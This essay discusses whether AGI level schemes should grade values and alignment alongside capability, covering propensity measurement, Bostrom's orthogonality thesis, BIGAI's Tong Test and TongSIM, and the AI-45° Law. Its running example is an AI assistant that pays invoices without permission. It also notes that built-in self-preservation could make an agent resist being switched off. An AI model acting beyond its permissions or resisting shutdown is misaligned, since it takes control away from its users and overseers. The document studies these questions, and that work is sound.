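# Whether AGI Levels Should Grade Values and Alignment as Well as Capability

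## Capability, values and what an AGI level is for

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that can do roughly the cognitive tasks that people can do. According to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), Mark Gubrud used the term in a 1997 paper, and Shane Legg independently coined it in 2001 for a book by Ben Goertzel. Writers have since applied it to many kinds of highly capable systems, so a dispute over whether a system "is AGI" may be about where to set the threshold.

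A level scheme replaces the single threshold with a series of graded steps. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a paper on how to judge claims about AGI, describes such schemes as a structured space in which an assessor locates a system. The familiar precedent is the Society of Automotive Engineers' six levels of driving automation, which start at level 0, where the human driver does everything. Sohl-Dickstein, Dafoe and colleagues (2023) drew that analogy when they proposed Google DeepMind's scheme in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*.

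People use AGI levels to compare systems and make forecasts, among other purposes. A shared scale lets a buyer or researcher compare two systems even if their makers report different tests. For forecasting, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, treats clarifying what is being predicted as a step that comes before assessing a forecast. Definitions of AGI vary widely. Some forecasters ask when machines will carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person, while others look for a measurable effect on the whole economy, so two people who expect the same events can still give different dates for AGI.

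The remaining use of an AGI level is deciding on safeguards. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, argue for graded scales of autonomy for this purpose. An agent that runs a fixed workflow may need little oversight, while one that acts independently may need rigorous checks and monitoring. Without gradations, regulators risk holding both to one standard that is needlessly strict for the first or dangerously loose for the second.

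A scheme that serves one of these uses well may serve another badly, and values are where the strain shows.

### An assistant with access to a bank account

Suppose a customer gives an AI assistant access to her bank account. The assistant reads each invoice, enters the right amount, picks the right payee and completes the transfer. But it sometimes pays invoices she never told it to pay.

Its skill with transfers is a **capability**, meaning something a system can do when it tries and conditions are suitable. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) reports a philosophical version of this definition, in which a system has a capability exactly when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". The paper also distinguishes competence (having the capability) from performance (showing it on a given occasion). An assistant that refuses to make a transfer may still be competent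 to make it.

Paying without permission is a **propensity**, something the system tends to do. **Value alignment** is the degree to which a system's goals and conduct fit human values or the intentions of those it acts for, so it includes whether this propensity fits what the customer wants or what people generally think acceptable. Value alignment is one propensity among many. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) lists it beside biases, stylistic preferences and personality-like traits.

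Capabilities and propensities also behave differently as quantities, which matters a good deal to anyone who wants to put both on a ladder. In a standard model from item response theory, a branch of psychometrics, the chance that a test-taker succeeds at an item is

P = σ(a(θ − b)),

where θ is the test-taker's ability, b is the item's difficulty, a sets how sharply success depends on the gap between them, and σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. More ability always helps. For propensities, Romero-Alvarado and colleagues replace the single difficulty with a lower limit b₁ and an upper limit b₂ and multiply two such curves:

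P = A · σ(a(θ − b₁)) · σ(a(b₂ − θ)),

with A as a scaling factor that brings the peak up to 1. The curve is now a hill. Success is likely inside the band between the limits and falls away on both sides. If the upper limit goes to infinity, so that there is no such thing as too much, the formula turns back into the ordinary capability model.

Their example is a choice between a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The 50% chance is worth the most on average, at $15, compared with $10 for the certain option and $5 for the 1% chance. A reckless chooser gambles on the $500 and a timid one takes the certain $10, so both do worse on average than if they had taken the 50% chance.

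The bank assistant's readiness to act without asking is a propensity of this kind. An assistant that asks for confirmation of every routine bill is nearly useless, but one that never asks is dangerous. The right range also depends on the task, since most customers would accept more initiative in paying the monthly rent than in making a first payment to a stranger. AGI levels only run from lower to higher, so a designer who wants to include this propensity has to choose the right range and then grade how close the system comes to it. Choosing the range requires a judgement about what people want, which can't be made by testing the assistant.

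Some evidence suggests that propensities are worth measuring in their own right. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues used prompts to push six families of language models toward one end or the other of four propensities: a preference for red over blue, risk aversion, introversion and ultracrepidarianism (pronouncing on things one does not know). They then estimated where each model had ended up. Estimates from one benchmark predicted behaviour on tasks not used to make them, and propensities and capabilities together predicted behaviour better than either alone. However, none of the four propensities is very close to value alignment, and the gain from combining them with capabilities was uneven. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, a follow-up by an overlapping team (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026), reports that the gain was in ultracrepidarianism, on benchmarks such as those where half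 the questions cannot be answered from the passage supplied.

### What "having values" can mean

Saying that an AI system "has values" may mean that it knows what people value, that it has motives of its own, or that it acts as people want. A test for one of these does not test for the others.

Knowing human values is a capability, and a system can have it without acting on those values. The bank assistant might explain flawlessly why spending someone's money without permission is wrong, score full marks on an ethics exam, and then pay the invoice anyway. Burnell and colleagues include "social cognition", the ability to interpret social information and respond appropriately, among the ten faculties in their taxonomy of general intelligence. Much of knowing what people value presumably falls under it.

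AI systems can have motives of their own. Designers of reinforcement-learning systems, which learn from rewards, sometimes build in a reward for exploring or gaining information, so that the system pursues something nobody asked for in the particular case. Romero and colleagues distinguish such motives from values. Their battery covers 28 propensities, with intrinsic motivation and the needs for achievement, affiliation and power in one group and ten values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz in another. For example, the need for achievement is a tendency to pursue excellence in one's own performance, whereas the value called achievement is a tendency to treat socially recognised success as important, for others as well as oneself. They make this distinction because psychologists do not treat the two as interchangeable in humans, but they leave open whether it holds for artificial agents.

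Schwartz's list of values includes power and hedonism as well as benevolence. A system that scored high on power would have values in the psychological sense, but the bank customer would have no reason to want that. A scheme that gives credit for having any motives may therefore reward motives that conflict with alignment.

Value alignment proper means acting as people want, and it has two parts. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, as published in English on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists misalignment with human intent and misalignment with human values separately. If the customer tells her assistant to empty a joint account so that her husband cannot reach his share, an obedient assistant follows her intent but wrongs him. The Code classes both kinds of misalignment as propensities and lists them separately from capabilities such as offensive cyber skill and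 long-horizon planning. According to a summary by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, the Code requires developers to examine both propensities and capabilities, along with "affordances" such as the tools a model can reach.

The instruments for measuring all this are new. For the battery, one language model wrote test items aimed at particular bands on a seven-point scale, and another judged each item's band without seeing the intended answer. Their bands matched exactly on 30.5% of 8,374 items and were within one point at both ends on 83.2%. Romero and colleagues used this comparison only to check the test items, not to estimate any system's values.

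### Three places to put values

A scheme can treat values as an **ingredient** of the score, as a **gate**, or as a **separate report**. For the bank assistant:

- As an ingredient: an assistant with 95 for handling payments and 45 for respecting permission gets an average of 70.
- As a gate: an assistant that pays without permission stays at level 2 however accurately it pays.
- As a separate report: the assistant is at level 4 for payments, and a second document records that it overstepped its permission in three trials out of a hundred.

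A scale that counts values as one ingredient of an AGI level can be called a mixed scale. One example is the Tong Test, from the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, which grades values alongside abilities. If a mixed scale averages its scores, an assistant with 70 for payments and 70 for permission gets the same result as one with 95 and 45, though a customer would want to know which of them she had.

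Gates prevent strength in one area from offsetting weakness in another. *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) defines such gates formally. An agent's score for each family of tests (reasoning, memory, tool use, social interaction and so on) is its worst result over the test batteries in that family. The agent reaches a level only if its score in every family clears the level's threshold. These gates cover only performance, but a designer could add a family of value tests without changing the structure.

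Alignment evaluations can also help determine whether a developer may release a model, without changing the model's capability level. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) proposes that before deploying a model capable of extreme harm, a developer should have very strong controls against misuse and very strong assurance from alignment evaluations that the model will behave as intended.

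If a system needs good values to reach a high level, the levels can mislead anyone who uses them to set safeguards. An assistant that can break into a bank's payment system, but has a record of acting without permission, would get the same low level as an assistant too incapable to hurt anyone. An official who looks only at the level will then put too few safeguards on the dangerous one. Shevlane and colleagues offer a heuristic that avoids this problem, which is to treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would suffice for extreme harm *assuming* misuse or misalignment. Applying it requires a capability score that hasn't been lowered for bad conduct.

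Separate reporting supplies that result. Burnell and colleagues would compare a system with a representative sample of adults who have at least an upper secondary education, and publish a profile of its standing on each of ten cognitive faculties, with no overall score. They call propensities, including alignment with human values, critical to study for deployment decisions, but leave them out of the profile. The worry is that more people will see a headline level than read the document behind it, so a developer who wants that level has no reason to improve what it omits. This is probably the best argument for a mixed scale, though it concerns incentives rather than what intelligence is.

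### Bostrom's orthogonality thesis

Discussions of whether values belong in a definition of intelligence usually cite the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal, meaning a goal an agent pursues for its own sake. The philosopher Nick Bostrom formulated the thesis in *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012), which describes intelligence and final goals as "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary". By intelligence he means, roughly, the ability to predict, plan and reason about how to achieve goals. On this view, a superintelligent machine could devote itself to counting the grains of sand on a beach.

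Bostrom attaches some weak constraints to the thesis. A very unintelligent system might be unable to hold complicated motives, and an intelligent one with an urgent wish to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. He also anticipates the reply that a sufficiently intelligent mind would discover what is good and so come to want it. This reply fails if David Hume was right that belief alone cannot move anyone to act without some desire. Even if Hume was wrong, the thesis still holds if an agent's standing desires could be strong enough to override its moral beliefs, or if high intelligence need not bring such beliefs with it. The bank assistant that knows the rule about permission and breaks it is a small-scale case of the same gap between belief and motivation.

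Bostrom's orthogonality thesis concerns what is possible. In a footnote, he says it does not make it easy in practice to give a superintelligence an arbitrary goal, or one that respects human beings, and elsewhere in the paper he expects simple goals to be easier to build than human-like ones. Stuart Armstrong defended a narrower version in *General Purpose Intelligence*, arguing that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist, both as theoretical constructions and as physically possible machines. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) gives a still more cautious version, that training a very capable system does not guarantee that it will have any particular final goal.

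Bostrom's thesis is a claim about what is possible, so it leaves open how ability and alignment are related in the systems people actually build. Almost any combination of height and weight is possible, for example, yet tall people tend to be heavier. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues from biology that what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. It concludes that evolved intelligence comes with values already in it, and that scenarios assuming an absolute separation between the two are highly unrealistic. This does not refute Bostrom, who never claimed that evolution, or any other process, produces all combinations equally often. But it is a good reason not to read his thesis as a finding that ability and values are unrelated in practice, which only measurement of existing systems could establish.

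The orthogonality thesis also doesn't settle how anyone should define a level. *Architectural Wisdom* (2026) observes that most working definitions treat AGI as a claim about capability and leave the system's goals unspecified. That describes how people use the term, and they can change their usage if they have a reason to. A licensing authority, for example, may refuse a skilled driver who drinks without confusing skill with sobriety. Someone who fully accepts the thesis can still want values assessed in the level, in a gate or in a separate report. Because she can't infer a system's values from its capability score, she has a reason to measure them somewhere.

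## The Tong Test: a value scale beside five ability scales

*The Tong Test* (Peng, Han and colleagues, 2024) proposed grading an AI system's values and abilities with the same test. The paper appeared online in 2023 and in the journal *Engineering* in 2024. "Tong" is the pronunciation of the Chinese character for "general". Song-Chun Zhu, the last of the ten authors, founded the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI) in 2020 and directs it.

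The test takes place in a simulated three-dimensional world, where an agent has a body and deals with objects, people and other agents. Peng and colleagues reject the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person through written conversation, because it gives only a pass or a fail, depends on the judge and involves no body. They also think fixed collections of problems are too narrow. Instead they define a task so generally that software can keep producing new ones:

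T = (φ_initial, φ_target), where φ = {s | fᵢ(s) = tᵢ, i = 1, …, k}.

Here s is a state of the world, each fᵢ is a feature of that state (such as the distance between two objects), and tᵢ is what that feature has to be. A task therefore has a set of acceptable starting states and a set of acceptable end states. For "fill the cup", the first set contains every scene with an empty cup and the second contains every scene with a full one, whatever else is in the room. States include what other agents believe, so letting someone know that the cup is full is also a task.

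An assessor grades the agent on six dimensions, each with five levels, producing a profile of six numbers. Five dimensions are abilities (vision, natural language, cognition and reasoning, motor skills, and learning) and the sixth is value. Peng and colleagues based the ability levels on milestones in infant development, the judgement of AI experts and a review of AI's progress. The agent's level on a dimension is the highest level of task it can complete there. One task can involve several dimensions. For example, cleaning a table might require vision at level 2, motor skills and reasoning at level 3, and value at level 2.

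A model that lacks an ability can still take the test because the platform has an adapter that supplies the missing ability with built-in software. For example, a language model without a body could use one provided by the platform. Its scores would then measure the model and the added software together.

### From survival needs to group values

The value scale starts with physiological and survival needs, moves on to emotional and social values, and ends with group values. Peng and colleagues drew on theories of human motivation, most obviously Abraham Maslow's hierarchy of needs (1943), which has bodily needs such as food at the bottom. They also cite Clayton Alderfer's theory of existence, relatedness and growth, and the work of Shalom Schwartz, whose ten values Romero and colleagues used in their battery of propensities. Schwartz's values don't fit a ranked scale very well, because they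 are different kinds of thing that people care about. It isn't clear why power, say, should be level 2 and benevolence level 4.

Peng and colleagues use "value" to mean a standing preference, which need not change from task to task. Their examples are preferring blue to red, tidiness to mess, and cooperation to competition. This notion is broader than the one in reinforcement learning, where the value of a state is the reward an agent can expect from that state if it follows a particular policy.

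A later paper by an overlapping team describes the values in more detail. He, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Formulation of AGI in the (C, U, V) Framework*, represent an agent by its cognitive architecture C, its skills U and its value functions V. They sort values into three tiers:

- V0 covers the agent's own interests, such as health, safety, a full stomach, pleasure and comfort.
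- V+ covers relations between individuals, such as recognition, privacy, belonging, reputation and responsibility.
- V++ covers the group, with democracy, civilisation and the rule of law as examples.

"The Tong Test" proposes that people start to care about one tier once they have satisfied the tier below. It doesn't say how the three tiers correspond to the test's five levels.

### Do general systems need values?

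Most definitions of AGI leave out values, so Peng and colleagues need an argument for including them. They begin by asking how many tasks a system must master to count as general. If 100 tasks aren't enough, 101 won't be either, and the same goes for any number. People can handle an unlimited range of tasks that nobody has listed in advance, so a general system should too.

A household robot, for example, might come across a crying baby, or a hundred-dollar bill on the floor beside some spilled coffee. Its developers can't write an instruction for every such case, so the robot has to work out for itself what needs doing. According to Peng and colleagues, its values make it choose one task over another.

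They call the resulting sequence the value-causality-behaviour chain. In their example, a monkey's hunger is the value that gives it the goal of getting some bananas. Physical laws limit how it can reach them, and the monkey uses its understanding of cause and effect to narrow down the means. It can't jump two metres straight up, so it climbs the tree.

In a 2025 feature in *Science*, Zhu makes the same point by comparing language models to parrots and AGI to crows. Parrots can mimic many words, he says, whereas crows can achieve their own goals in the real world. BIGAI and Peking University supported the feature, and BIGAI reprinted it on its website as *Science杂志报道中国科研团队AGI突破* ("*Science* reports a Chinese research team's AGI breakthrough").

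He and colleagues add that values limit how far skills can grow. Monkeys can physically rub sticks together for long enough to make fire, but they see no point in it, so they never learn how. If that is right, a system with a poor set of motives will stop learning early, however capable it might have become.

The argument about N tasks is a good reason not to define generality by counting tasks, but a weaker reason to say that a system must choose its own tasks. An assistant that can do whatever people ask also faces an unlimited range of tasks, but its users supply the goals. If someone says "keep the house safe while I'm out", the assistant may decide to move a cup and turn off the stove without wanting anything for itself. Peng and colleagues describe a value system as "one feasible approach" to building an AGI that generates useful tasks, so they don't claim that no other approach could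 work.

A larger gap is that the argument, as it stands, supports having motives but doesn't show that they must be good. As evidence that self-driven systems work, Peng and colleagues cite research in which curiosity led AI systems to discover skills that they could combine to solve harder problems. Curiosity does make a system generate tasks, but it might also lead a robot to push a cup off a table to see what happens. Value alignment, which the paper lists as one of the five features of AGI, therefore needs further justification, and Peng and colleagues base theirs on trust. They argue that people have to trust an AGI to do its tasks correctly and, more importantly, to follow society's rules and morals. This is a sensible requirement for a robot that will live with a family, but it concerns which systems people should accept into their homes, and a system could fail to meet it and still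 be general.

### A cup on the edge of a table

An assessor tests values by putting the agent in a scene without giving it a clear goal and watching what it does. In Peng and colleagues' example, a cup sits dangerously close to the edge of a table. If the agent moves the cup somewhere safer unprompted, they take this as a sign that it values safety.

Moving the cup takes some skill, since the agent has to notice it, predict that it may fall and pick it up without spilling it. But the agent might have a motive other than safety, such as liking tidy tables or wanting to protect its owner's crockery. It might also have no motive beyond the act itself, if its developers rewarded it thousands of times for moving cups away from edges and it now does so automatically.

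An agent that leaves the cup alone is just as hard to interpret. It may not care whether the cup falls, but it may also have failed to see the cup, been unable to grip it, or decided that the owner wouldn't want anyone to touch it. An assessor who gives a low value score in all these cases is partly grading vision and dexterity.

In extra trials, the assessor could check that the agent can move the cup by telling it to, and that it has noticed the danger by asking whether anything in the room is dangerous. If the agent passes both checks but still leaves the cup where it is when nobody prompts it, lack of skill is a poor explanation.

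The assessor could distinguish concern for safety from habit by varying the danger. An agent that wants to prevent injuries should hurry to move the cup if it contains boiling water and a baby is crawling underneath, but it has little reason to move an empty plastic cup on a low table. It should also deal with a loose shelf or a knife within the baby's reach, even if it never encountered either in training. An agent that moves every cup but ignores the knife has probably learned a habit of moving cups rather than a concern for safety.

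Peng and colleagues take a step in this direction by proposing that software generate new scenes for every test, so that agents can't memorize a particular room, and by suggesting that some scenes include people. This would expose a habit tied to one layout, but not a broader one such as moving any fragile object away from any edge. The distinction between a habit and a value matters less as the habit gets broader. If an agent protects people in every situation an assessor can think of, even when doing so interferes with its other goals, a buyer needn't worry much about whether its behavior counts as a value. A test with one cup provides much weaker evidence.

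Another problem is that the cup scene rewards initiative, which can be a fault, as it was in the bank assistant. In an example from Peng and colleagues, a small child asks a robot for sharp scissors, and the robot should refuse. A fair value test would need many scenes like that one, where the agent should hold back or ask first. Otherwise the most meddlesome agents will get the best scores.

### Turning six numbers into one level

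The Tong Test paper has no rule for turning its six numbers into one of the five AGI levels promised in its abstract. Peng and colleagues say that an AGI's level should reflect both the level on each dimension and how well the dimensions work together, and they suggest the six-number profile as a possible way to report results. The work by He and colleagues doesn't supply a rule either. They use the name "Tong Agent" for an agent that has reached the human level in C, U and V, but set no numerical threshold for this.

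The choice of rule can reverse the order of two systems. The agents in this table are invented:

| Agent | Five abilities | Value | Mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 in each | 1 | 4.3 | 1 |
| B | 3 in each | 3 | 3.0 | 3 |
| C | 1 in motor skills, 5 in the other four | 5 | 4.3 | 1 |

The mean puts A well above B, and the minimum puts B above A. Giving value more weight in the mean doesn't change this as quickly as one might expect. If value has weight w and the abilities share the remaining 1 − w, then A's score is

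5(1 − w) + 1·w = 5 − 4w,

which is below B's score of 3 only if w is more than one half. Value would have to count for more than all five abilities put together. The geometric mean (the sixth root of the six levels multiplied together) penalises low scores more heavily, but it still gives A about 3.8.

Using the minimum score prevents a system with one low score from reaching a high level, but it gives A the same level as C, which has excellent values and poor motor skills. Someone who saw only the level couldn't tell which of the two would be unsafe around children.

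Another problem with means is that they treat a step on one scale as equal to a step on any other. Nobody has shown that going from level 1 to level 2 in value is worth as much as going from level 4 to level 5 in vision. Wang (2022) points out in *The Comparison and Measurement of Artificial Intelligence* that people may be able to compare things they cannot measure, because some pairs have no order or because there is no natural unit. A and B are a pair with no order, since A is better on five dimensions and B is better on the sixth. Any rule that ranks one above the other involves a decision about how much values matter.

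This complicates forecasts of when a system will reach level 4 on the Tong Test. If the level is the mean, an agent like A has already reached it. If the level is the minimum, the date also depends on how fast systems improve at value tests, so a forecaster who expects rapid progress in ability could reasonably give a much later date.

The AGI researcher Ben Goertzel would probably prefer to keep the profile as six separate scores. In Mindplex's *The Tong test for AGI*, he says standard environments and tests are useful for systems in development, provided people treat them as tools to play with and not as definitive measuring devices. He says general intelligence isn't precisely defined in the way that temperature and pressure are, and he thinks a single litmus test for AGI isn't meaningful. Six scores are at least more useful to an engineer than one, because they show where a system is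 weak.

### Motives and safety

An agent can reach a high level on a scale of motives and still be unsafe. The scale begins with survival, and He and colleagues describe the lowest tier of values as serving the agent's own interests. In one of their examples, a hungry agent in a kitchen puts food ahead of its other needs. By the same logic, a robot with a nearly empty battery might go to its charger and leave a crying baby on the floor. Bostrom argued in *The Superintelligent Will* that agents with very different final goals would all have reason to preserve themselves. People may one day need to switch off an agent that would rather stay on, and building in self-preservation makes that harder.

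The top of the scale isn't obviously safe either. People who care deeply about a group sometimes treat outsiders very badly, and an AI system devoted to one company or country could do the same. Peng and colleagues anticipate some of this. They say it is essential to build systems, independent of the AGI, that constrain the tasks it sets itself and how it carries them out. They want its conduct to fit the values of human society rather than those of particular individuals or organisations.

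Asking for both good values and outside constraints is consistent, just as passengers want both a careful driver and working brakes. But it means that even the test's designers wouldn't let an agent act unconstrained because of its value level. An official deciding what an agent may do would also need to know how good the constraints are, and none of the six numbers measures that.

According to the feature on BIGAI's website, the computer scientist Stuart Russell asked Zhu at a 2023 conference on AI safety how people could keep AGI agents in check. Zhu replied that developers could gradually loosen an agent's "capability and value space", much as engineers first keep robots in a cage and then give them more permissions. He noted that self-driving cars already operate on specific roads. Agents would get more freedom once they had proved safe and controllable.

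This plan is reasonable, and it makes values a condition for each new permission rather than one component of an average score. It also requires a trustworthy way to tell when an agent has met that condition. Zhu argues that people will be better able to control agents if they can represent an agent's cognitive architecture explicitly and understand how it works. Developers who have written the value functions themselves may be able to read them directly instead of guessing from what happens to a cup, which would be an advantage. But Peng and colleagues also allow for implicit value systems, such as those an AI learns from examples of human preferences, and assessors would still have to judge those by watching behaviour.

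The same feature suggests that an AGI's architecture might incorporate a mutual theory of mind, roughly the golden rule of treating others as one would like to be treated. Theory of mind is the ability to work out what others think and want. It doesn't guarantee good treatment of others, since con artists have it too. Even an agent that sincerely followed the golden rule could go wrong if it wanted very different things from people. For example, a robot that doesn't mind strangers opening its memory might see nothing wrong with opening someone's diary.

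### Whose values?

"Human society" does not agree on its values. The wording of the top tier hides some of the disagreement. Almost everyone says they favour democracy and the rule of law, but governments differ greatly over what those words require. Even people who share a list of values may rank them differently.

He and colleagues build this into their framework. They give each agent a set of preference parameters, θ_agent, which represents its innate leanings and the norms it has learned from its culture. The agent uses these parameters to select which values to act on in a given situation. One agent may put wealth before health, and another the reverse. The researchers say the same setup can represent both individualist and collectivist cultures.

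This works well enough as a description of how agents differ, but a test also needs a way to decide which answers are better. Suppose a household robot learns that its owner has an infectious disease and hasn't told the neighbours. Privacy belongs to the middle tier and the good of the community to the top one. The tiers describe the order in which people come to care about things, so they don't settle which value should take priority when two conflict. Two assessors in different countries could use the same five levels and still grade the same conduct differently, because one might mark the robot down for telling the neighbours and the other for keeping quiet.

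BIGAI would probably reply that leaving values undefined is worse. He and colleagues argue that models such as ChatGPT absorb conflicting value systems because they learn from the writing of very different people, and may then give answers that depart from "mainstream societal norms". In their view, designers would avoid this by defining clear values in advance. Language models do already have leanings that nobody explicitly chose, and a written list would at least give people something to argue about. However, someone still has to decide what goes on the list, and appealing to the mainstream means siding with the majority wherever a minority disagrees.

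Others object to using humans as the standard at all. *The Trap of Presumed Equivalence*, a paper introduced in the blog post *Beyond the Imitation Game*, argues that autonomous artificial systems may develop goals and values that diverge from ours. A scale that runs from hunger to citizenship would not cover such motives, and assessors might miss the ones that mattered most.

The ability scales raise a similar worry because they draw on child development. IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* warns that a test designed for humans might not mean the same thing for a machine, whose abilities don't come bundled as ours do. BIGAI's own measurements support this.

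### What BIGAI has measured so far

When the Tong Test paper came out, the sceptics' website The NESS (2023) wrote that it proposed features an AGI would need but didn't exactly lay out an operational test. According to the World Robot Conference's brochure *迈向通用人工智能* ("Toward artificial general intelligence", 2026), Zhu's team released TongTong in 2024 as the world's first general intelligent agent. TongTong is a virtual girl who lives in a simulated world and, according to BIGAI, acts on her own desires and goals. In *Framework, Prototype, Definition and Benchmark*, an abstract for a talk at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), Zhu says that TongTong's intelligence, as measured by the Tong Test, is on a par with that of a child of three or four. He also says that morality and social norms emerge from the (C, U, V) framework, and presents this as a solution to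 AGI safety. The abstract contains no scores for either claim.

Other systems have plenty of scores. *TongSIM* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, December 2025) describes a simulation platform for training and testing agents with bodies. The platform has 115 indoor scenes and an outdoor town. Zhu and Yujia Peng, the Tong Test paper's first author, both worked on it.

One of its tests comes close to the subject of values. A simulated four-legged robot has to cross a circular area 20 metres in radius, in which 30 pedestrians are wandering about at random. The robot gets a score from 0 to 1 for each of four things:

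- Efficiency depends on how quickly it arrives.
- Success is the share of trials in which it reaches its destination.
- Safety is 1 for no collisions, 0.5 for one to three, and 0 for more than three.
- Social norm compliance depends on how much of the time it spends inside people's personal space, which extends 1.2 metres around them.

Sun and colleagues then combine these into a total out of 100:

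Total = 100 × (0.2 × efficiency + 0.2 × success + 0.3 × safety + 0.3 × compliance).

They compared a person steering the robot from a keyboard with two automatic planners. Both planners used A*, a standard route-finding method, but one steered around nearby obstacles using the Dynamic Window Approach (DWA) and the other using Model Predictive Path Integral control (MPPI).

| Controller | Efficiency | Success | Safety | Compliance | Total |
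|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human operator | 0.89 | 1.0 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 92.7 |
| A* with MPPI | 0.73 | 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.31 | 43.1 |
| A* with DWA | 0.42 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 10.4 |

Safety and compliance (good manners) make up 60% of the total, so the score mixes values with ability, and a high score on one can offset a low score on the other. A robot that always arrived in the shortest possible time but knocked people over on the way would get 40. A robot that never left its starting point, and that no pedestrian happened to approach, would get 0 for efficiency and success but 1 for safety and compliance, for a total of 60. The better planner, which reached its destination in 60% of trials, got 43.1.

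The results are good evidence that these two planners can't get through a crowd politely. Sun and colleagues attribute this to a lack of social understanding, which is plausible, although they compared only two traditional planners. The results are much weaker evidence about values, because the robot was given a destination and didn't choose its own task. The best score also came from a person controlling the robot by keyboard, so it reflects her own manners.

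Another TongSIM test shows how easily trained behavior could pass for a value. An agent has to search several rooms and clear away paper balls. Sun and colleagues trained one by reinforcement learning, and it cleared everything in 60% of trials, compared with 100% for people. If that agent tidied a messy room without instructions, it would be doing what its training had rewarded, but an observer might think it valued order.

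Sun and colleagues also tested language models. In one test, a model has to seat a group of simulated guests, each with likes, dislikes and quarrels, and must talk to them to find out what they want. The team wrote 7,000 of these problems and gave each preference one of three strengths. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest average score, 47.8 out of 100. To see whether models prioritized strong preferences, the team subtracted the share of weak preferences a model satisfied from the share of strong ones. The difference was positive for all ten models and largest for GPT-5, at 15.4. The test measures knowledge of what people value, but it can't show whether a model cares about those people, because a good host and someone who wants to exploit the guests would both need this skill.

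Gemini 2.5 Pro again scored highest, this time among 17 models on a set of eight household tasks, but it averaged only 24.5 out of 100. GPT-5 scored 69 for choosing suitable gifts and under 4 for building with blocks. A child would be unlikely to have that combination of scores, which makes it hard to say what age or stage of development GPT-5 has reached. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are a poor guide to what newer ones can do.

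The household scores also appear on the institute's public website for the test, BIGAI's *Artificial General Intelligence Evaluation System*. The site names value as one of six core dimensions, alongside vision, language, cognition, motion and learning, but its ranking has columns only for household tasks such as counting objects, setting tables and tidying rooms, not for value. The Tong Test paper, the (C, U, V) paper, *TongSIM* and Zhu's abstract don't give any system a value grade either. Without such grades, outsiders can't check whether two assessors would put the same agent at the same value level, or whether that level would predict the agent's behavior in an unfamiliar room.

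## The AI-45° Law: safety and capability as two axes that should rise together

In *Towards AI-45° Law*, Yang, Lu and colleagues (2024) also separate a system's abilities from its conduct, plotting capability on one axis and safety on the other. They propose that developers keep the two in balance on the way to AGI. Equal progress on both follows a 45-degree line. All four authors work at Shanghai AI Laboratory, which is a different institution from BIGAI and is directed by the last author, Bowen Zhou.

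The AI-45° Law is a guiding principle about what developers ought to do, whereas Moore's law describes how the number of transistors on a chip has grown. If capability advanced much faster than safety for a decade, developers would have violated the AI-45° Law, but that would not disprove it. The laboratory thinks capability is already outpacing safety, and complains in later papers that the gap is growing.

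### Three layers and five levels

Yang and colleagues sort methods for making AI trustworthy into a "causal ladder" with three layers. They borrow the idea from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, whose ladder of causation runs from noticing that things occur together, to predicting what an action will do, to imagining what would have happened if someone had acted differently.

- The approximate alignment layer brings a system's behaviour roughly into line with human values. An example is supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate approved answers.
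- The intervenable layer lets people check and correct a system's reasoning. For example, an accountant might spot a mistaken step in the bank assistant's plan and change it before any money moves.
- The reflectable layer has the system examine its own conduct. After paying a fraudulent invoice, the assistant might work out that a phone call to the supplier would have exposed the fraud, and then call next time.

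The paper also defines five levels of trustworthy AGI. The bank assistant can illustrate these too:

1. Perception: it reads the amount correctly from a smudged or doctored invoice.
2. Reasoning: it reaches its conclusions by steps that a person can follow and check.
3. Decision-making: it holds back a payment when it can't tell whether the invoice is genuine.
4. Autonomy: it runs the account for months without exceeding its permissions.
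5. Collaboration: it negotiates with a supplier's AI agent without being cheated or joining in a fraud.

The paper's graph puts capability on its own axis, but its five levels partly build capability in. At level 5, for example, an assistant that can't negotiate isn't trustworthy, and neither is a skilled negotiator that takes bribes.

### What would make the line 45 degrees?

Yang and colleagues give no units for either axis, and they leave validation of the framework to future work. Without units, the angle has no definite meaning. Suppose a model improves from 80% to 90% on a capability test and from 90% to 99% on a safety test. Measured in percentage points, the gains are 10 and 9, so the model has moved at nearly 45 degrees. But it is just as reasonable to count failures, which have fallen by half on the capability test and by nine-tenths on the safety test, so safety seems to have improved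 much more.

To say that developers should follow the diagonal, one needs a reason why a step on one axis is worth a step on the other. Expected harm could provide one. If a system fails on a task with probability p, and a failure does harm h, then the expected harm is ph, and

log(ph) = log h − log(1/p).

Suppose the capability axis is log h, where h is the harm a failure causes, and the safety axis is log(1/p), where p is the probability of failure on a task. This assumes that more capable systems do proportionately more damage when they fail. Expected harm per task then stays constant exactly when capability and safety rise by the same amount. For example, an assistant that handles $1,000 payments and loses one in a hundred has an expected loss of $10 per payment. If it starts handling $10,000 payments, it must lose no more than one in a thousand to keep the expected loss from rising above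 $10.

This gives the diagonal a meaning, but it has drawbacks. Nobody knows how harm grows with scores on capability tests, and the rate of catastrophes is hard to estimate because one can't run a thousand trials and count them. People also tend to use more capable systems more often, so total harm could rise even if harm per task didn't. And a system can follow the diagonal from a starting point that was already too dangerous.

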